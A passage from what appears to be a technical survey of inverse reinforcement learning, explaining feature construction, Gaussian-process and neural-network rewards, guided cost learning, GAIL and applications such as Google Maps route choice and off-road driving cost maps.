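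The last two rows show the effect of feature construction most directly, and the difference between them is small. This is probably because a linear reward was already nearly adequate, since six of the nine learned features are single base features, such as "hard left turn". The most interesting conjunction penalises turns on a highway, except soft right turns, which usually lead to an exit ramp.

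### Gaussian process rewards

Conjunctions of yes-or-no features can only produce rewards that jump between constant levels, as Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. A penalty that grows gradually as another car approaches would need many thresholds. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid conjunctions altogether. Their method, GPIRL, estimates rewards u₁, …, uₙ at n support points, which are particular combinations of feature values. It then infers the reward of any other state from its similarity to these points. The similarity of two states with features x and x′ is

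k(x,x′) = β exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²),

where β sets the overall scale and λⱼ the relevance of feature j. If λⱼ is 0, the feature has no effect on the reward. If it is 4, a difference of one unit in that feature alone reduces the similarity to 14% of its maximum. The reward of a state is

r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u.

The vector k(x) holds the similarities between the state and each support point, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the support points. In the headlights example, four support points with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 0 reproduce the reward exactly, even though no one supplied the conjunction as a feature.

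GPIRL adjusts u, β and λ together to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, plus a term that favours simple rewards with few relevant features. On a 32 × 32 Objectworld, 16 demonstrations of eight steps each were enough to learn a reward that produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. On the simulated highway with yes-or-no features, GPIRL was only slightly better than earlier methods on the training road but much better on new roads, because the other methods had explained the training road with the wrong features. Levine and colleagues chose these tests to be hard for linear methods, and they expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when features that make the reward linear are already known.

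The method slows down as the number of support points, n, grows. Each optimisation step builds K, which takes time proportional to n² times the number of features, and inverts it, which takes time proportional to n³. Inverting K would take roughly 1,000 times as long with all 1,024 cells of the grid as with 100. Levine and colleagues therefore use the states in the demonstrations and a random selection of others. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, but a more intricate reward needs more. Wulfmeier and colleagues argue that this can make GPIRL unworkable for complex rewards in large state spaces, and they use a neural network instead.

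### Features from a vanishing policy gradient

The methods above all plan with a known transition model. Metelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs neither a model nor a list of reward features. The learner first fits a policy with adjustable parameters φ to the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal among the policies of this form, no small change in φ can increase the expected reward, so its gradient must be zero:

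Σ d(s,a) Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a | s; φ) = 0.

The sum runs over states and actions, and d is the expert's occupancy measure. The learner estimates d from the demonstrations and computes the gradient of log π from the fitted policy. Only the action values Q are unknown, and the equation is linear in them, so the learner can describe every solution with a set of basis functions.

Turning Q-function features into reward features would ordinarily require the transition model, because r(s,a) equals Q(s,a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Metelli instead subtracts the value of the current state, V(s), and uses Q(s,a) − V(s) as the reward. On average, this adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the original reward. Adding such a term is called potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policy is optimal.

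Consider a driver who meets junctions A and B equally often and has a single parameter φ. The probability of taking the short road is e^φ/(1 + e^φ) at A and e^2φ/(1 + e^2φ) at B. With φ = 1, these are 73% and 88%. Let g_A and g_B be the amounts by which the short road is better than the long one at each junction. The gradient is zero when

0.197 g_A + 0.210 g_B = 0, which gives g_A ≈ −1.07 g_B.

The only remaining pattern, in which the short road is better at one junction and worse at the other, becomes the single reward feature. The second derivative, unlike the gradient, shows at which junction the short road is better. φ = 1 gives the highest expected reward if the short road is better at B, and the lowest if it is better at A. In larger problems many patterns remain, and Metelli uses second derivatives to choose the reward that most strongly penalises departures from the expert's policy.

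The inferred reward depends heavily on the form of the policy, which now determines some of what the choice of features determined before. If the driver had a separate parameter for each junction, both gaps would have to be zero, and the learner would conclude that the driver was indifferent between the roads. Even a softmax expert who takes the short road 73% of the time because it is worth more would look indifferent.

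Metelli tested the method on a taxi problem with finitely many states and on two continuous control tasks, including driving a car up a hill. Agents learned faster with the recovered reward than with the true one, probably because Q − V accounts for an action's later consequences as soon as the agent takes it. They also outperformed behaviour cloning, although the method uses behaviour cloning to fit the expert's policy.

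### The base features that remain

MMPBoost, LEARCH, FIRL, GPIRL and Choi and Kim's method all recombine base features that a person has to supply. Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that a domain expert can list everything relevant to the reward, but it was a large one in table tennis. Muelling and colleagues considered FIRL but chose their features by hand, because FIRL would still have required them to define the relevant components. They also worried that useful features might be complicated combinations of those components, and that redundant ones might dominate the reward. The elbow feature, for instance, has to be calculated geometrically from the ball's landing point, its angle and the opponent's position. None of these methods could have constructed a feature for spin, because none of the recorded quantities described it.

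Rewards that people can read still usually depend on hand-picked features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes such features as the usual requirement when the reward is not a neural network. Someone also has to notice that a feature is missing before programming it or, as Bobu (2022) proposes, teaching it to the robot separately.

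## How does a neural network take the place of reward features?

A neural network passes the base features through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer outputs the reward as a single number. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed how to train such a network within maximum entropy IRL. The time to compute a reward depends on the size of the network, not on the number of demonstrations.

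### Visit differences as an error signal

Let x(s) be the base features of state s, and let the network compute the reward r(s) = f(x(s); θ), where θ now stands for all its weights. Training maximises L, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. The weights affect L only through the rewards, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors for each state:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [∂L/∂r(s)] × [∂r(s)/∂θ].

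The factor ∂L/∂r(s) follows from the linear method, whose gradient is the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. Suppose that every state had a feature of its own, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weight of this feature would be the state's reward, and its expectation would be the expected number of visits to the state. Therefore

∂L/∂r(s) = n_E(s) − n_θ(s),

where n_E(s) is the expert's average number of visits to s and n_θ(s) is the number expected under the softmax policy for the current reward.

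The factor ∂r(s)/∂θ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. Backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks, computes it by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the inputs. The error signal at the output is usually the difference between the correct answer and the network's answer. The correct reward of a state is unknown, so Wulfmeier and colleagues send the visit difference back through the network instead. If the expert visits a state more often than the model does, this signal raises that state's reward. All states share the same weights, so the rewards of states with similar features tend to rise too.

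Linear maximum entropy IRL is the one-layer case. If a single output unit connects directly to the inputs, with no constant term, then r(s) = θ·x(s) and ∂r(s)/∂θ = x(s). The gradient becomes

Σₛ [n_E(s) − n_θ(s)] x(s),

which is once again the expert's feature expectations minus the model's.

One round of training has five steps:

1. Run the network on the features of every state to obtain a reward for each.
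2. Run the backward value pass for these rewards to obtain the softmax policy.
3. Run the forward visitation pass to obtain the expected visits.
4. Subtract the expected visits from the expert's visits.
5. Backpropagate the difference and update the weights, usually with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

Steps 2 and 3 are unchanged from the linear method, so the learner still needs a known transition model and plans with it after every update. A method that learns a neural reward without a transition model must also replace these two steps.

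A neural network also makes training less predictable. Fitting a linear reward is a convex problem, but with hidden layers the optimiser can stop at weights that are only locally best. Wulfmeier and colleagues therefore restarted the optimiser a few times from random weights.

### The headlights example with two hidden units

To reward exactly one of "daylight" (x₁) and "headlights on" (x₂), a network needs only two rectified units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

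h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

r = h₁ − 2h₂.

The table shows a check of this formula. Its last three columns cover the earlier example, in which the driver uses headlights only at night, when half of all trips take place, and the learner's current model switches them on at random.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | r | Expert's trips | Model's trips | Error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
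| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% | −0.25 |

The unit h₂ equals 1 only when both conditions hold, so it is the conjunction x₁ AND x₂ that the linear method lacked.

The error signal is nonzero in every row, but it cancels for a linear reward because the errors sum to zero over the rows with x₁ = 1 and over the rows with x₂ = 1. If a network has the units h₁ and h₂, both with an output weight of zero, the gradient is −0.25 for the weight on h₂ and 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0 for the weight on h₁. The first update therefore lowers the reward for using headlights in daylight. Trips with headlights on in daylight then make up less than 25% of the model's predicted trips, so the gradient for the weight on h₁ turns positive and the reward for using headlights at night rises.

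The hidden units start as random combinations of the inputs. Backpropagation adjusts each unit's input weights with the same error signal, multiplied by the weight that connects that unit to the output.

### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their method with linear maximum entropy IRL, GPIRL and Choi and Kim's feature construction. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each. They generated demonstrations from an optimal policy but replaced 30% of the actions with random ones. To score a learned reward, they computed the best policy for it and measured how much value that policy lost under the true reward, both on the training grid and on new, randomly generated grids.

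One benchmark was Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects. The linear method could not represent its reward. GPIRL learned the reward well from few demonstrations, but the network needed more to match it. With 64 demonstrations, both methods handled additional, irrelevant colours. However, with continuous distances as features, the network showed signs of overfitting on new grids as the number of irrelevant colours grew.

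Wulfmeier and colleagues designed the other benchmark, Binaryworld, to have a more complicated reward. Every cell is randomly red or blue, and the nine base features are the colours of the cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise, so knowing the colour of any one cell does not help much in predicting the reward.

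Here the network clearly outperformed the other methods. Binaryworld violates GPIRL's assumption that similar states have similar rewards. Changing one red cell to blue can turn a positive reward into a negative one, yet the two patterns have a similarity of 61% under GPIRL when every feature has a relevance of 1. Two patterns with four blue cells each have the same reward, but their similarity is only 2% if their blue cells do not overlap, because they then differ in eight places. GPIRL got the rewards of some familiar patterns right but was inaccurate on unseen ones, and it would have needed more demonstrations to cover all 512 patterns. Choi and Kim's method also did poorly, because it would need a separate conjunction for each pattern, or 252 conjunctions even if it ignored the patterns with zero reward.

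A network can instead count. If n is the number of blue cells, four rectified units reproduce a reward of 1 for four and −1 for five:

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

The network Wulfmeier and colleagues used had nine inputs and about 46 adjustable parameters. Its units were smooth sigmoids rather than rectified ones, but the formula suggests why such a small network was enough.

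The result does not show that a neural network is necessary. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stacked Gaussian processes in layers, so that one layer transforms the features before the next compares them. They argued that most deep models need too much data for IRL. With 128 demonstrations in Binaryworld, their method recovered the reward more accurately than GPIRL, with a large advantage on new grids. They did not compare it with a neural network, so the two benchmarks do not show which approach is better when demonstrations are scarce.

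### Learning the base features too

In these tests the network still received useful base features, such as the distance to the nearest red object. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues encoded only which object, if any, was in each cell, so the network had to learn spatial relations from that input.

One study used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position on the map. The filters in its first two layers each covered a 3 × 3 block, so the reward of a cell could depend on the 5 × 5 block around it. Three more layers turned the results into a reward for each cell. This network needed more demonstrations than one given ready-made features, but its performance approached the same level as the number of demonstrations grew. It could not have done better, because the benchmarks compute the true reward from the ready-made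 features.

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) trained convolutional networks on a year of driving by 13 people in Milton Keynes. The drivers covered more than 120 kilometres of footpaths and cycle lanes in a modified golf cart, producing over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 metres each. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and the networks received three numbers for each 25-centimetre cell of a square grid: the average height of the laser points, their variation in height, and whether the cell was visible. The researchers modelled the cart's movement as steps between cells, which let them plan with a known transition model on 10,000 states.

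They compared the learned cost maps with the hand-made one in use on their vehicles. For each method, they set the cost limit so that it rejected all of a set of artificial paths that ended in collisions, then counted how many human-driven paths it also rejected.

| Cost map | Human paths rejected |
|---|---|
| Hand-made | 44% |
| Standard convolutional network | 47% |
| Network that pools neighbouring cells | 100% |
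| Network that combines pooled and unpooled information | 21% |

All three networks predicted human driving better than the hand-made map, but only the last was better at telling passable ground from obstacles. Pooling summarises each neighbourhood by its largest value, which helps where laser points are sparse but loses the exact position of obstacles. The combined network keeps both the summaries and the exact positions.

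In another test, one scanner was misaligned. An error of one degree can make distant flat ground look uneven. The hand-made map then rejected 97% of human paths, while the combined network rejected 53%, because the demonstrations showed people driving over ground that produced these readings. An engineer would have had to discover this fault before writing a feature for it.

The learned maps blurred the boundary between high-reward and low-reward ground near obstacles. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner attribute this to the demonstrations, in which people mostly drove along the middle of the path. The maps also left out moving pedestrians, which a separate part of the planning system handled.

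Later projects have applied convolutional rewards to other vehicles, though on a smaller scale. In *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel*, Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula (2024) trained a network on 500 simulated dockings. A path-planning program produced the demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether the method can learn from human captains. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that predicts a reward map from images and trajectories, for robots that move among people.

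### Route choice in Google Maps

In Google Maps, as with the Pittsburgh taxis, a road map supplies the transition model. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) used a graph with 200 million states, each a road segment. Each action is a permitted move from one segment to the next, and its outcome is certain. The 110 million training trips came from users with navigation switched on. An average car trip covered 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments.

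Every destination defines a different MDP, in which the trip ends on arrival. The reward for a stretch of road can be the same in all of them, but the policy has to change because the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action, but a table of policies needs that many for every destination, which makes it 200 million times as large. Learning a reward also means that the system needs little computation to answer a request. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google computes the rewards of the whole graph in advance and stores them. When a user asks for a route, a fast graph search finds the one with the highest total reward without running a neural network.

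Training was the harder problem because the inner loop has to plan over the graph for every batch of trips. Barnes and colleagues made several changes to reduce this computation.

They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. This also let the models learn local habits. A model trained on one region predicted trips in other regions less well.

They then compressed the graph. Computers store it as a table with as many columns as the busiest junction has exits, so most rows are largely empty. Splitting the busiest junctions into several smaller ones removes columns, and merging a segment that has only one exit with the segment after it removes rows. The merged segment's features are the sum of the two segments' features, which gives the exact reward if the reward is linear but an approximation if it is a neural network. Together, splitting and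 merging made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on accuracy.

Another change gave the backward pass a better starting point. The standard version begins with information only at the destination, and each sweep carries it one segment further. Barnes and colleagues begin with the value of the best single route from every segment, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. The soft value they need adds up all routes but is often only slightly higher. This change made training 16% faster without loss of accuracy.

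The final change was a new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which assumes that a driver chooses the next H segments by softmax and then follows the best route to the destination. With an unlimited H this is maximum entropy IRL, and with H = 0 it is maximum margin planning. With H = 1 it is a form of Bayesian IRL in which drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it. The steps after H need only a shortest-path search, which takes much less computation than the soft backward pass. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, weighing many options nearby and only approximating the rest of the trip.

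A limited horizon also avoids an instability caused by loops in road networks. Longer routes are individually less probable, but there are more of them. If each segment led to two others and had a reward of −0.5, the combined weight of all routes would grow by a factor of 2e^−0.5, or 1.21, with every extra segment, and the partition function would be infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved that maximum entropy IRL has a finite loss only if the corresponding factor for the whole graph stays below 1. They saw large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero.

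### What the network added

Nearly all of the system's 360 million parameters lie outside the neural network. Each one adjusts the reward of a single edge in the road graph, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. The regional networks have 144,000 parameters in total, and a linear reward has 3,900. Engineers chose the base features, which include predicted travel time, distance, road type, speed limit and surface. Training started from a reward that they had already tuned by hand.

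Barnes and colleagues compared the parts in nine cities. The table shows the percentage of trips in which the traveller took exactly the route with the highest reward. The last four rows use RHIP.

| Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Linear | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Neural network | 46.3 | 50.0 |
| Separate adjustment for each edge | 49.3 | 54.1 |
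| Neural network and separate adjustments | 50.3 | 55.6 |

For cars, the separate adjustments alone gained 6.5 percentage points over the hand-tuned reward, and adding the network gained another 1.0. For two-wheelers, the network added 1.6 points. The average negative log-likelihood of car trips, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the observed choices, fell from 26.7 with the separate adjustments alone to 2.9 with the network. The network therefore helps more with predicting the range of routes people take than with picking the best one. Under maximum margin planning, however, adding the network to the separate adjustments reduced the match for cars from 48.5% to 46.8%.

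The choice of probabilistic IRL algorithm mattered less than the form of the reward. With the full reward, RHIP matched 50.3% of car trips and maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.051).

The separate adjustments do well partly because they correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. Drivers used the road, so the learner gave it a large positive adjustment. This adjustment improves the route, but it reflects a mistake in the data rather than a preference for gated roads. It also applies only to that road, whereas a network can score a newly built road from its features.

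The reported improvement of 16–24% is relative to the hand-tuned reward. Worldwide, the share of car trips that the system matched exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, so about half of trips still differed at least slightly from the system's route. The 24% is for two-wheelers, for which worldwide data were not available. Barnes adds that the learned reward improved users' routes in live experiments, but gives no figures.

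All the demonstrations came from people using navigation. Many were probably following a route Google Maps had suggested, so the match rate partly measures agreement with Google's earlier recommendations. Outside researchers cannot check how much this matters, because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, also warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict how drivers would respond to a new toll or a road closure. They find that the evidence from transport is strong for planning on large networks but limited for real interventions and transfer between networks.

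## How can one method dispense with both the model and the features?

Relative entropy IRL still needs a list of features, and Wulfmeier and colleagues' networks still need a known transition model. Guided cost learning (Finn and colleagues, 2016) removes both requirements. It trains a neural network on sampled trajectories and, as the network changes, retrains the policy that produces the samples.

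### A neural cost and a sampled partition function

Finn and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards. A network with weights θ computes the cost of each step, and c(ζ) is the total along a trajectory ζ. As in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(−c(ζ)). The learner has N demonstrations and M sampled trajectories, which it draws from a distribution q. It minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations,

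L(θ) = (1/N) Σ c(demonstration) + log [(1/M) Σ exp(−c(sample)) / q(sample)].

The first term falls when the network assigns lower cost to the demonstrations. The second is an importance-sampling estimate of the log partition function, and it falls when the network assigns higher cost to the samples. Without the second term, the network could reduce the loss by assigning low cost to every trajectory.

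Let w = exp(−c(sample))/q(sample) be the weight of a sample. The gradient of the loss is

average of ∂c/∂θ over the demonstrations − Σ w (∂c/∂θ) / Σ w.

If the cost is linear, ∂c/∂θ is the feature total, and the formula is again the difference between the expert's average and the model's. The formula also holds for any other differentiable cost. If the cost is a neural network, backpropagation starts from 1/N for each demonstration and −w/Σw for each sample. These values replace the visit differences that Wulfmeier and colleagues computed by planning.

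### Moving the samples to where the cost is low

The best sampling distribution is proportional to exp(−c), because every sample then has the same weight. In the earlier example with feature counts of 0, 10 and 20, one trajectory got almost all the weight because the sampling policy produced all three equally often. A policy that produced them in proportion to exp(−c) would draw that trajectory nearly every time.

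Since this distribution depends on the cost, Finn and colleagues start with a random controller, or one that roughly follows the average demonstration, and repeat four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated tests).
2. Add them to the trajectories from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network on random batches of demonstrations and samples.
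4. Improve the controller for the new cost, but limit how far it can change.

Classical IRL solves a whole planning problem between reward updates. This method instead updates the cost between single steps of policy improvement. Gleave and Toyer explain that the controller need not be optimal at each stage because the importance weights correct for the difference between its trajectories and the ideal ones.

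The controller minimises expected cost minus entropy. If it minimised cost alone, it would produce only the single best trajectory, without the variety that the estimate needs. Finn and colleagues confirmed this in a point-mass test, where the learner without the entropy term recovered the right average motion but no variation around it.

The batches mix samples from many controllers, so Finn and colleagues divide each trajectory's exp(−c) by its average probability under all of them. Suppose the first controller had a 0.001 probability of producing a good trajectory and did so by luck, while the current controller has a 0.5 probability of producing it. Dividing by 0.001 would multiply the trajectory's weight by 1,000, and the trajectory would dominate the batch. Dividing by the average, about 0.25, multiplies the weight by only 4.

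The method also adds the demonstrations to the batch and estimates their probabilities by fitting a single Gaussian distribution to them. In the point-mass test, the relative entropy between the learned and true trajectories was 273 with these estimates and 231 with the correct probabilities, a small increase compared with the one caused by dropping the weights altogether.

### The transition model inside the policy optimiser

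To improve the controller, the learner has to predict how the robot will respond to different motor commands. Finn and colleagues use a method that fits a separate linear model at each time step to predict the next state from the current state and action. A standard backward calculation then gives the best controller for these linear models. These models are accurate only near the latest trajectories, so the method lets the controller change only a little in each round. A rough global model, fitted to all the transitions so far, reduces the number of new samples each fit needs.

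Guided cost learning is therefore model-based. It does not need to be given a transition model, but it estimates one and plans with it. Ho and Ermon (2016) note in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this makes it sample-efficient but limits it to systems that such linear models describe well.

As in MPAIL2, the cost update uses only trajectories the robot actually followed, so errors in the linear models do not directly distort the cost.

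### Two penalties on the shape of the cost

The networks in the simulated tests had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, far more than 20 or 30 demonstrations can determine. Earlier methods penalised large weights, but Finn and colleagues argue that this is often insufficient for a network, where different weights can affect the cost to very different degrees. They penalise the way the cost changes over time instead. With cₜ for the cost at step t, the two penalties are

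Σ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

Σ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

The first penalty discourages abrupt changes in the slope of the cost, in both demonstrations and samples. The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and penalises any step on which the cost rises by more than 1, because an expert trying to reach a goal should make steady progress. A sequence of costs 5, 4, 3 incurs neither penalty. For the sequence 5, 1, 3, the changes are −4 and +2, so the first penalty is 36 and the second is 1.

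The slope penalty improved performance in every setting of two simulated tasks, reaching for a target and inserting a peg into a hole. Without it, the arm never got the peg in. The progress penalty helped in three of the four settings.

These penalties encode some of the knowledge that engineers used to put into features. The progress penalty assumes that the task ends at a goal, which is true of placing a plate but not of walking. The network's structure also encodes such knowledge, because its last layer computes a squared distance in a space of learned features and adds a fixed penalty for motor torque. Gleave and Toyer count such choices among the tricks the method needs in practice, and note that the choices suit the goal-reaching tasks on which Finn and colleagues tested it.

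### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues also tried the method on a PR2, a research robot whose arm has seven joints. People moved the arm by hand to provide 20 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a plate into a particular slot of a dish rack without breaking the plate. Finn and colleagues had first written a cost function for this task by hand, but it made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the other task, the robot poured 15 almonds from one cup into another and was scored on the share that landed in the target cup.

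The table compares guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL. "Joint policy" is the controller the robot learned together with the cost, and "reused cost" is a new controller it trained afterwards on the finished cost.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Joint policy | Reused cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
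| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

In the neural-network rows, both methods used the same kind of network and the same penalties, so the gap mainly reflects the adaptive sampling. Guided cost learning also needed fewer samples. It learned the dish task from 90 five-second trajectories, or seven and a half minutes of motion. The affine cost, which had no hidden layers, failed at pouring, so the network was necessary for that task, at least with these inputs.

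The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters most for IRL because it shows that the method can learn a good policy without learning an equally good cost. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost tends to describe the task only near the trajectories the robot sampled. For a new cup position, continuing to learn the cost during practice worked better. They suggest that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. That gives the robot a working policy, but on the harder task the method did not produce a reward that another learner could rely on.

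The dish cost did transfer to other slots. One likely reason is that someone chose to give the network the gripper's position and velocity relative to the target slot, so its inputs for a new slot were similar to those for an old one.

In the pouring task, the robot could locate the cup only through its camera. Finn and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress 3,000 images from the demonstrations into a few feature points, which served as inputs to the cost. They also tried to learn the cost directly from the pixels, but this failed because too many costs fitted the demonstrations.

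### The cost as part of a discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of competing networks. The generator produces artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that a sample is real. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* shows that guided cost learning is a GAN with a particular form of discriminator.

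If real samples have density p and generated ones have density q, the best possible discriminator is D = p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator has to learn this ratio as a whole. In guided cost learning, the controller is the generator and the learner can calculate q, so only p is unknown. Putting the maximum entropy model in place of p gives

D(ζ) = [exp(−c(ζ))/Z] / [exp(−c(ζ))/Z + q(ζ)].

The discriminator learns by minimising the usual classification loss, −E[log D] over demonstrations minus E[log(1 − D)] over samples. Let m(ζ) be the average of exp(−c(ζ))/Z and q(ζ). Apart from terms that do not depend on Z or θ, the loss equals

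log Z + E_demo[c] + 2 E_mix[log m],

where E_mix is the average over an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_mix[exp(−c)/m],

which is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function from a mixed batch. With this Z, the derivative with respect to θ is the same as in guided cost learning. The generator, for its part, minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D. Substituting D turns this into c + log q + log Z, so the generator minimises expected cost minus entropy, exactly as the controller does.

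The junction example shows the advantage of putting q into the discriminator. Suppose the ice has melted, so that the short road is always worth 9 and the long road 8, and the expert still takes the short road 73% of the time. The table gives the best discriminator, D, for three learners. Its log-odds, log[D/(1 − D)], equal −c − log Z − log q.

| Learner's short-road trips | D, short road | D, long road | Difference in log-odds | Difference after adding log q |
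|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 35% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 55% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |

As the learner's behavior approaches the expert's, an ordinary discriminator becomes less able to distinguish the two, and the difference between the roads disappears from its output. In the discriminator that includes q, the roads' costs still differ by the correct amount, 1.

The equivalence has been more useful as theory than as an algorithm. Gleave and Toyer report that the GAN version of guided cost learning performs poorly in practice, partly because comparing whole trajectories complicates training. Its successor, adversarial IRL, compares single state-action pairs and is designed to learn a reward that stays valid when the transitions change.

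### Matching the expert's occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon started from the observation that many IRL methods learn a cost only to derive a policy from it. They asked what policy results if the cost can be any function of the state and action. Its expected total under a policy is Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a), where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure. Maximum causal entropy IRL then looks for the cost that maximises

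min over policies π of [Σ (ρ_π(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)) c(s,a) − entropy of π],

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. This is the standard form of a constrained problem, with c(s,a) as the multiplier for the constraint ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a). The solution is therefore a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Feature matching imposes k such constraints, one per feature, whereas an unrestricted cost imposes one for every pair. Since

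π(a | s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′),

each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, and a perfect match reproduces the expert's.

With real data, matching the demonstrations exactly is undesirable. A few demonstrations miss most state-action pairs in a large environment, and a learner that matched them exactly would never enter any state they missed. Restricting the cost to a weighted sum of features avoids this, but the learner may then fail to imitate the expert unless the features are very well chosen.

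Ho and Ermon allow any negative cost but add a penalty that depends on the costs assigned to the expert's data. The resulting policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, minus a multiple of the policy's entropy. This divergence is zero only if the measures are equal. Up to a constant, it is also the best score that a discriminator can achieve at telling the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's:

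max over D of E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))].

Here D is the probability that a pair came from the expert, whereas Ho and Ermon use D for the probability that it came from the learner.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) turns this into an algorithm. In each round, it runs the current policy in the environment, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then improves the policy using −log(1 − D(s,a)) as the reward. For the policy step, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a model-free method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The discriminator is a neural network that takes the state and action directly as input, so GAIL needs no reward features. It also never estimates a transition model, even a local one.

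GAIL needs neither the model nor the features, but it does not recover a reward. Its discriminator does not contain q, so D is ½ everywhere when the learner matches the expert perfectly, as in the last row of the junction table. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the discriminator's log-odds measure how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the learner does, which is not a reward. Practitioners usually discard the discriminator and keep the policy.

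### What the neural reward added

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true cost and gave the learner small sets of the experts' trajectories. They compared GAIL with several methods, including two that used the same policy optimiser and amount of practice but a cost that was linear in a list of features.

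The differences were largest on the harder tasks. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, both linear methods did worse than a random policy. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every number of demonstrations tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Across the locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with an arm.

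GAIL's advantage over behaviour cloning depends partly on Ho and Ermon's decision to keep only about 50 state-action pairs from each trajectory. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) used the same procedure in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explain that it deliberately makes imitation harder, because behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories. GAIL's advantage over the linear methods does not have this weakness, because all three methods had the same data.

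### Millions of steps and rewards with the wrong sign

GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment samples. Ho and Ermon found that it took about as many as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true cost. Kostrikov and colleagues put the figure at up to 25 million steps, or about 10 million with a newer policy optimiser. At the PR2's rate of 20 steps per second, 25 million steps would take about two weeks of continuous motion. Guided cost learning used 9,000 steps on the dish task. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that guided cost learning's fitted linear models greatly reduced the number of steps it needed.

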